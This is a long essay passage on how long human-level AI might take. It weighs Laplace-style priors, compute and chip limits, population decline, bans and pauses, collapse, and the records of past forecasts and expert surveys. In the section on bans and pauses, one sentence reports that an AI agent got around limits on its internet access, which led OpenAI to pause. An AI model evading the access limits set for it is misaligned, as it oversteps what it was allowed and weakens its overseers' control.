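| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 71 years | 42% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 63% | 46% |
| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 79% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 years | 91% | 84% |

The table shows that the 70 failures are weak evidence on their own. Someone who started with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year should now estimate 1 in 1,070, which is almost the same. Davidson concludes that a very low chance of AGI in the near future has to come mainly from believing, before research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. People who say that AI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long are relying more on that earlier belief than on the failures.

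### Counting research or computing power

Counting each calendar year as one trial is odd, because only a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and very many do now. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in years of researchers' work. The other was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He used percentages because he was uncertain, by many factors of ten, how much research or computing power would be required in total.

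AI research was growing quickly when he wrote. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, while the effective number of researchers across all fields in America had grown by about 4% a year. Each calendar year therefore contained more trials than usual, which raised the forecasts.

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
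|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson then combined the three units, along with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version under which AGI had been likely by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His most cautious choices gave 1% and 5%, and his most aggressive gave 18% and 35%. Even with the most aggressive choices, AGI was more likely to arrive after 2100, or never, than by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

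The forecasts based on computing power depended on what would happen after 2020. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and he considered spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest training run. Spending soon passed the lower figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

Faster growth in computing power affects the forecast in two ways. It means that more trials have already failed and, if it continues, that more trials will take place in the years ahead. Laplace's rule gives a simple illustration if each doubling of computing power counts as one trial. By Davidson's figures, the largest system of 2020 used about 59 doublings more computation than a dollar could buy in 1956. If the largest system's computation has since grown fourfold a year, that adds 12 doublings by 2026,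 for a total of 71 failed trials.

| Growth after 2026 | Chance of success by 2036 | Chance of no success by 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 22% | 26% |
| Fourfold a year until 2036, then doubling every three years | 22% | 59% |
| Doubling every three years from now on | 4% | 68% |
| Fourfold a year until 2036, then none | 22% | 78% |

The first row would require about 10^60 times as much computation by 2126, which is physically out of reach. In the last row, the chance stays at 78% forever because without growth there are no more trials. That assumption is too strong, since researchers could still find better methods for the same hardware. But the table shows how human-level AI could take centuries even though computing power is growing rapidly now. Much of the chance of success falls in the years of rapid growth, and if those years pass without success, the remaining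 chance accumulates very slowly.

Davidson found the same pattern for research. In one calculation, he assumed that the number of researchers grows by about 13% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Estimated as of 1956, this gives a 34% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years and a 28% chance that it takes more than a million. If each calendar year counts as a trial instead, the first chance is 20% and the second is negligible.

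A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* proposed counting the people interested in AI's timing instead. If their number grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever wonders about the date will do so during the last doubling before AI arrives. Someone who assumes they are a typical member of this group should therefore expect AI within about one doubling. But the same reasoning would make any technology with a growing following look imminent.

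### How arbitrary the choices are

The starting date is just as open to dispute. If failures count from the usual date of 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 42% chance of no success in the next 100 years. That chance falls to 21% if they count only from 2000, when Davidson thinks computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. It rises to 79% if they count from 1650, when philosophers were beginning to describe thought as the manipulation of symbols.

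Davidson replies that the starting date matters much less when the first guess is low. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, his estimate for 2036 is 4.8% starting in 2000, 4.2% starting in 1956 and 2.3% starting in 1650. Someone could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work. The estimate is then 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the estimate rises to 3.1%.

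Other critics reject treating AI research as a series of trials. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Research does build on earlier research, and nobody in 1957 could have produced AGI by a lucky guess.

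Davidson tested this objection with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low and then rises, coming within a factor of two of the simpler model's after about 50 years. This is because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

The result changes if the forecaster does know that several parts are missing. Under Laplace's rule in 2020, the chance of success by 2036 is 20% with one missing part, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. By 2120, the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%. These numbers support Brooks's pessimism about the next decade or so more than his dates of 2200 or 2300. They also depend on the parts being unrelated. The chances would be the same even if researchers had easily solved 997 of 1,000 problems, which might suggest that the last three are easy too.

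### What the rule leaves out

The most serious fault of these methods is that they leave out nearly everything people have observed about AI. They would give the same answer in 2026 even if no computer had ever translated a sentence. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose. He asked what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only a yearly message with the amount of research and computing power and the news that AGI had not arrived. The answer is a starting point that people still have to adjust for everything else they know.

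Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. A 20% chance of AGI by 2100 means odds of one to four. Suppose someone thinks the recent gains in mathematics, programming and long tasks were four times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. The odds become even, and the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 falls from 80% to 50%. That chance falls to 29% if the gains were ten times as likely, and to 10% if they were 36 times as likely.

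Nobody can measure this ratio. Someone who thinks current methods lead to human-level AI will choose a high number, and someone who agrees with Brooks will choose a number close to one. The calculation still shows that a person who starts from Davidson's estimate can take recent progress seriously and still assign a substantial chance to a very long wait. To make that chance small, they need an argument that the progress would have been very surprising if AGI were far away.

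### Whose disagreement counts

Ord's argument depends on whom a forecaster counts as an equal, not on trials or starting dates. He suggests that it would be reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who was then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. But one extreme forecast can change such an average a lot. Suppose nine forecasters each give a 5% chance to a wait of more than a century, and a tenth gives 70%. The average is 11.5%, and the tenth forecast accounts for more than half of it. Whether a broad timeline gives much weight to centuries therefore depends on whether the group includes people like Hanson and Brooks.

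Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Forecasters read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and react to the same new models. Sarma and colleagues note that all the main forecasting methods share significant limitations, and that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so nobody can check which experts deserve more weight. They also observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. That weakens one of Ord's reasons, because combining the views of experts who already have the same information adds less knowledge than he hopes.

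Ord can answer that a possible shared mistake is a reason to make the range even wider. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure of a narrow range, but it doesn't help decide where to centre it. A wide distribution centred on 2300 needs evidence for that date just as one centred on 2038 does. If the experts share a mistake, they may have confused success on tests with general ability, which would make their dates too early, or they may equally have underestimated how far current methods can go, which would make their dates too late.

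## What would have to slow down for it to take centuries

Anyone who expects human-level AI to take centuries has to explain why the yearly chance of its arrival would stay low for so long. If that chance is constant, it must be about 0.35% to give a 50% probability of waiting at least 200 years. At 5% a year, the probability of waiting that long is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

The rate doesn't have to be constant. Suppose a forecaster puts it at 5% a year for the next 15 years, because AI is improving quickly, and at 0.3% a year after that. The chance of no arrival in 200 years is then 0.95^15 × 0.997^185, or about 27%. The result depends heavily on how long the rate stays low.

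| After 15 years at 5%, the rate | No arrival within 100 years | No arrival within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| Falls to 0.3% for 30 years, then returns to 5% | 2.5% | 0.015% |
| Falls to 0.3% for 100 years, then returns to 5% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Falls to 0.3% for good | 36% | 27% |

A 30-year slump hardly changes the chance of a two-century wait, because more than 150 years with a 5% annual chance of arrival still follow it. This forecaster also can't make centuries her best guess. At 5% a year, the chance of arrival within 15 years is 54%, so her median is about 14 years away and at most 46% of her probability falls later than those 15 years.

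A forecaster may lower her estimate of the yearly chance of success, as Laplace's rule does, because years of failure persuade her the problem is harder than she thought. Otherwise, something has to slow the research. Computing power could stop growing, the number of researchers could shrink, governments could forbid the work, or a war or collapse could interrupt it.

### Chips, power and money

The leading AI companies have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of that total at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, they will use about 80%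 of it within five years.

After that, they can't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027, seven doublings would take it past the world economy's present output by 2034.

Chip production is already a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the largest cloud companies would spend more in 2026 if they could get enough advanced chips and memory. The machines that print these chips are extremely complex, and 80,000 Hours says the number in use is growing by only 20% a year. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst who appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, to be the main constraint by 2030, and doesn't expect electricity in the United States to be a problem.

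Larger projects also take longer to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. These longer lead times would delay OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But builders can sometimes go much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

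Because of these limits, some people expect human-level AI either soon or much later. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years, with little new human-written text to train on. The post concludes that the wait would be "possibly decades".

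Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a way to check whether it could be centuries. They model how METR's time horizons depend on computing power:

1. A model's horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find.
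3. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms therefore settles into steady growth in proportion to it.
4. Horizons and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of horizons.

They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they estimate that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

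The same rule shows how far growth would have to fall to cause a much longer delay. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months while computing power grows fourfold a year.

| Growth in computing power | Time for the horizon to double | Time to reach a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 4 months | 4 years |
| 30% a year | 21 months | 22 years |
| 3% a year | 16 years | About 190 years |

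If spending stays flat and chips keep getting cheaper at their historical rate, Epoch AI's figures imply growth of roughly 30% a year. Growth of 3% means that spending rises only about as fast as the world economy and chips don't improve at all. A shortage of money or factories could therefore plausibly delay human-level AI by years or decades, but a delay of centuries also requires chip technology to almost stop improving.

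If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would still improve under the model's second step, but more and more slowly. In a simple version, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take about a thousand years.

AI below human level could weaken this limit by finding more efficient algorithms or helping to design better chips. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this by assuming that experiments, rather than human or machine labour, limit research. They say the model would become inaccurate if AI began to improve itself through software alone. 80,000 Hours says that might not happen, because a company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips for their experiments. Its progress might therefore only double, though it could also speed up tenfold or twentyfold. Even a doubling would cut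 the 190-year wait to 95 years.

### Fewer people to do the research

Hanson thinks a shrinking population could halt innovation for centuries. He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that innovation gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, but that a larger and richer economy can pursue more ideas. In his view, these two effects have roughly balanced for a long time. If the economy shrinks to half its peak size within the same mode of growth, he expects innovation to fall to at most half its peak rate and not to recover fully until the economy regains its old size. He also cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which technological growth falls towards zero as the population shrinks.

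Hanson's *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, published on Overcoming Bias, estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the economy grows for another 30 years and then shrinks forever, and that innovation is proportional to total output. If the economy doubles every *D* years while it grows and halves every *H* years afterwards, the whole decline produces the same amount of innovation as *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) more years of growth would.

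The world economy has recently doubled about every 24 years. With an average of 1.48 children per woman, the population would halve about every 60 years, and Hanson uses the same halving time for the economy. The decline would then add 43 years' worth of innovation, for a total of about 73. The total would be 58 if the population halved every 30 years, and 92 if it halved every 120. He thinks it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with only that much innovation.

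In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, another post on the blog, Hanson expects a decline to begin in about 40 years and last several centuries, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, make the population grow again. His median date of 2150 would fall inside this pause.

His argument matters most to people who already expect a long wait. His survey of researchers implied another 372 years at a steady pace, and 92 years' worth of innovation would cover only about a quarter of that, so human-level AI would not arrive until after the decline. But if measured trends are even roughly right, human-level AI needs far less than the 58 years' worth of innovation in his lowest estimate, and population decline will come too late to stop it.

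The demographic part of the argument has some support. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Thompson interviews in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, says that "peak child", the highest number of children the world will have, might already have passed. He also warns that current fertility rates are estimates, because nobody knows how many children a generation of women will have until those women are about 50.

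Governments may find births hard to influence. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, points out that China's birth rate rose after the one-child policy began in 1980. When the policy ended in 2015, births rose for two years and then fell steeply. Hanson believes large enough payments to parents would raise births, but doubts elites would accept the social changes that came with them.

The argument that fewer people would mean a long halt in AI research is weaker. A commenter on Hanson's first post objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but wouldn't stop. The objection holds for the early decades, since a population that halves every 60 years would still innovate at half the peak rate 60 years after the peak. AI researchers are also a tiny part of the population, so their number could keep growing long after the total began to shrink.

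Hanson allows that cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing, but much less capable AI might be enough. If the number of researchers halves every 60 years, each researcher's output has to rise by only 1.2% a year to keep total research constant. For total research to grow as fast as the economy has, each researcher's output has to rise by about 4% a year. Cold Takes suggests that automation and lower barriers to entering research could make up for slow population growth, but cautions that such conclusions come from simple growth models and aren't settled science. A decline in population could last centuries, but it would start slowly enough for ordinary research tools to offset much of its effect on research.

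### Bans and pauses

Scarce chips or researchers would make human-level AI harder to build. A ban could delay it by centuries even if it were easy to build, so a forecast of the actual date has to consider politics as well as technology. Many forecasts leave politics out. Katja Grace and colleagues asked the researchers they surveyed to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Forecasters who extend a trend also usually assume that nobody will stop the work behind it.

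Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that human-level AI is technically too hard to build within a century, and an independent 10% chance that a ban or disaster prevents it for that long. The chance of a wait of more than a century is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and nearly half of that comes from cases where a ban or disaster is the only obstacle.

The companies' pauses in 2026 were far too short to delay human-level AI by centuries. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Amodei called for slower progress in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he spoke of gaining an extra year or two.

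80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, want the world to develop the ability to coordinate a pause if necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of AI development. Those tools could make a longer halt possible, but neither proposal commits anyone to one.

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because work normally resumes when a pause ends, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides to lift it. But he hasn't settled how capable a system must be for the moratorium to ban it. If it banned only systems far beyond human level, human-level AI might arrive with little delay.

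A ban that lasts a century has to survive many changes of government. If its chance of ending is the same every year, that chance must be below 0.7% for the ban to have better than even odds of lasting 100 years. At 5% a year, it would probably end within 14 years.

Keeping a ban in place could also get harder over time. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI may eventually drive most economic growth, so stopping it would mean giving up nearly all further improvement in living standards. A ban would be harder to enforce, too, if computation kept getting 30% more cost-effective every year. A training run that costs $10 billion today would then cost about $20,000 in 50 years, and governments would have to watch far more people. Ord suggests that restrictions could extend to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment, which would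 also slow the fall in computing costs.

He also thinks people underestimate how much moral norms can change. Most researchers don't want to clone humans, so no government has to watch every laboratory. A long moratorium might become normal in the same way and discourage companies from investing in AI. But cloning offers much less money and military power than human-level AI would.

A ban lasting years is plausible, but one lasting decades would need the major powers to agree to it and allow inspections. A ban lasting centuries would probably require nearly everyone to stop wanting the technology. Hanson adds that deliberately slowing AI would make it harder to reach human level before the population declines. On his assumptions, a ban of only a few decades could delay human-level AI by centuries.

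### War and collapse

A war could damage AI research badly without destroying civilisation, because very few factories make the most advanced chips. Building a new one takes four to five years in peacetime. A war that also cut off suppliers or killed skilled workers might double that, but the delay would still be about a decade. War can also speed up research, as one of Hanson's commenters suggested, and governments that saw AI as a weapon would have a strong reason to rebuild quickly.

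A delay of centuries requires a much deeper collapse. Hanson's rule that innovation depends on the size of the economy gives a rough idea of how deep. If the economy doubled every 24 years after the collapse, it would take 24 years to recover from losing half its output, about 80 years from losing 90%, and about 160 years from losing 99%. Survivors might rebuild faster because they would be using known technology. But if growth averaged only 1% a year, recovery from a 90% loss would take about 230 years.

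To delay human-level AI, a disaster also has to happen before it arrives. If the chance of a collapse is *c* a year and the arrival rate of human-level AI is *r*, the chance that collapse comes first is roughly *c* / (*c* + *r*). Suppose, only for illustration, that *c* is 0.1%. With an arrival rate of 5% a year, collapse comes first about 2% of the time. With a rate of 0.5%, it comes first about 17% of the time, because a longer wait leaves more time for a collapse.

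## How well long-range forecasts have done

Estimates of the yearly chance of human-level AI, or of how long a slowdown might last, ultimately rely on judgement. AI researchers have published such judgements since the 1950s, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known check of past AI forecasts. It uses a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected from literature published from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

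Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone predicted only a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, he used their date unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century". This made the predictions comparable but removed the uncertainty they expressed. For example, McCarthy's range of five to 500 years would become a single date about 250 years ahead.

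The experts disagreed widely, and their dates were often fifty years apart. The clearest pattern was that many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and the gaps between when they were made and the dates they gave followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts add nothing to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They found no support for the popular idea that people predict it will arrive just before their own deaths.

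Their conclusion about experts goes further than the evidence. They compared how far ahead people predicted, but not how accurate the predictions were, because nobody knows the true date. One group can be more accurate than another even if their guesses are equally distant, as they concede. The predictions that had already failed also had to be fairly short-range, since a 1970 prediction of a hundred-year wait can't fail before 2070. The clustering of predictions around twenty years is better evidence. If people had based their dates on the state of the field, the expected wait should have changed as the field did, but about twenty years remained a popular answer.

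Only seven of the 95 dates in the database fell after 2100, three of them from experts, and nobody can check any of the seven yet. The database shows that many people expected human-level AI too soon, but a prediction that it would arrive in 1980 is wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or 2330.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why predicted dates for AI are likely to be poor. According to the psychological research they cite, experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. They also distinguish "grind", which is progress through more work and money, from insight. People can predict grind reasonably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom extremely late. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a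 conjecture from 1859, even though they know exactly what needs proving. If Brooks is right that human-level AI needs ideas nobody has had, there is little reason to trust anyone's date for it, including his own of 2300.

### How optimistic the pioneers were

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, read many of the early predictions in context and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be solving the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

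Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate this optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, was not a careful reporter. He gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely move down a straight corridor.

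Another famous quotation is real, but Muehlhauser thinks that people misread it. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when machines are better at it, as long as the machines are better still at something else. Simon may therefore have meant literally that machines would be technically able to do any human work.

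After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The search behind the database found only three predicted dates published from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Experts have therefore not promised human-level AI in every decade, and the clearest failed predictions come from a small number of people in one period.

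The later predictions come from a narrow group too. In a collection of 65 forecasts that began with the same institute's search, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists (five), futurists who mostly knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). He suggests that early scientists who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the published forecasts would give earlier dates than the field typically expected.

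In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. The fifty years ended in 2022. Even someone who believes that the systems of 2026 are AGI would probably agree that it took longer than that, so the most pessimistic group was right and the majority was wrong. But "more than 50 years" was the longest option, so the poll can't separate those who expected 60 years from those who expected 600.

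### Long waits that turned out short

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that predictions about technology are usually "far too conservative". He thought people extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. People often cite four examples as proof that experts can be much too pessimistic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has used some of them in arguments about AI.

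The best-known example is Wilbur Wright's forecast about flight. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The only evidence for the remark is people's memories, and Fred Kelly, the brothers' authorised biographer, gave the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur had just had a disappointing season of glider tests, and he was probably expressing frustration more than making a considered forecast.

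On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* said in an editorial that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer was mocking Samuel Langley, whose expensive aircraft had just fallen into the Potomac River, and based the number on a joking comparison with the evolution of birds' wings. The estimate shows how little the writer knew about the subject, but it wasn't an expert forecast.

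In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The story comes from Rabi, and Richard Rhodes retells it in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). In December 1942 Fermi led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction. His estimate had left room for that outcome. If a good forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen.

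The Go example is the most relevant to AI. In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the *New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go, as saying it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than 19 years later. Hut was not an AI researcher, but many people who knew Go well shared his view that the methods used for chess would not be enough. They were right, but the new methods came much sooner than Hut expected.

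People remember these four forecasts because they were so wrong. Suppose a thousand people each predict that some invention is at least fifty years away, and 980 of them are right. The forecasts are 98% accurate, but the 20 wrong ones still supply plenty of good stories. The best stories would sound the same if only 200 people had been right, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the forecasts were overall. To find out whether long forecasts are usually too pessimistic, we also have to count the ones that came true, and hardly anyone records a remark from 1901 about something that did take fifty years.

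Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. Simon predicted ten years for chess, and it took 40. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but more than seventy years later no fusion plant supplies electricity. The examples of pessimism show only that a person can be doing the decisive work without realising how close it is to success.

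### Surveys of researchers

A survey avoids relying on hand-picked examples because it also counts people who would never have published a date. In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop there. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. "Every aspect" is a very high bar, but the result shows that doubt was common even among people who attended AI conferences.

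*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports surveys from 2012 and 2013 that gave much earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The surveys used an easier definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do most human jobs rather than every task. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The surveys went to 549 people, and 170 replied.

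| Chance that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 1% |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 4% |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 16% |

The means are much later than the medians because an answer can be thousands of years after the median but only slightly before it. A single answer of the year 5000 would raise the mean 50% date by about 18 years. The mean of 2081 therefore reflects a few very distant dates rather than a typical view. Ford's average of 2099 has the same weakness. The means also leave out everyone who answered "never", so they omit some of the strongest doubts.

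The median depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, and people who had attended AGI conferences were the most likely to answer. They made up 42% of the replies, and their median was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 18% of respondents said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% said that the chance of HLMI existing would never reach 50%.

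AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the median HLMI forecasts from all four surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour | Gap |
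|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some publications give slightly different years for the same survey, such as 2056 for the 2016 one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

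The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years in only eight, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Nearly half of that fall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. New wording can't explain that change, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as before. But the forecast dates haven't moved earlier with every survey. The 2016 median was two decades later than the one in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, perhaps because AI Impacts asked about a harder target.

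Only about 10% of the researchers contacted for the 2024 round replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for participants. The answers also came before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026, so the median of 2042 may already be out of date.

### Fifty, a hundred and two hundred years

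The late dates for full automation of labour raise more doubts about what these surveys measure. The researchers who run the survey say that reaching HLMI seems to imply that full automation has already happened or is close. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect HLMI to exist and keep improving AI for several generations before every job can be automated.

Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody directly contradicted themselves, but the samples were too large for chance to explain a gap of decades. In 2022, AI researchers' median estimate was a wait of 142 years on one question and 37 years on the other. Someone could quote the first number to show that experts expected a wait of more than a century, or the second to show the opposite.

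*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gives median individual answers for full automation of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers suggest that many respondents had not thought about the date in much detail, and they are better read as "a long time" than as the results of a calculation. Sarma and colleagues note that changing how a survey asks the question can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The five-year change in the HLMI median between 2023 and 2024 is smaller than that.

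The most recent answers come from a small poll in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already exists, another 44% expected it within five years, and only 4% thought it impossible. But 52% said that it requires a fundamental discovery. At least 18% of the respondents must therefore believe both that AGI needs such a discovery and that it exists or will arrive within five years. A poll this small is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it shows that researchers can agree with Brooks's premise and reject his conclusion.

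### A panel that can check its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, since AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

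If half of the 80% falls before 2050, the experts give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by then, so their median without the condition is later than 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions. The remaining 20% covers dates after 2100 and the possibility that AGI never arrives. So the experts take a wait of more than 74 years seriously, but most of them don't have a very long timeline.

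The question also asks what a group of people will say, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. Some of the 20% could cover futures in which AI does everything in the definition but the panel still disagrees about whether to call it AGI. *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, now states that on another question the experts were predicting what share of the panel would choose a scenario. The institute had originally presented the result as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected this after criticism.

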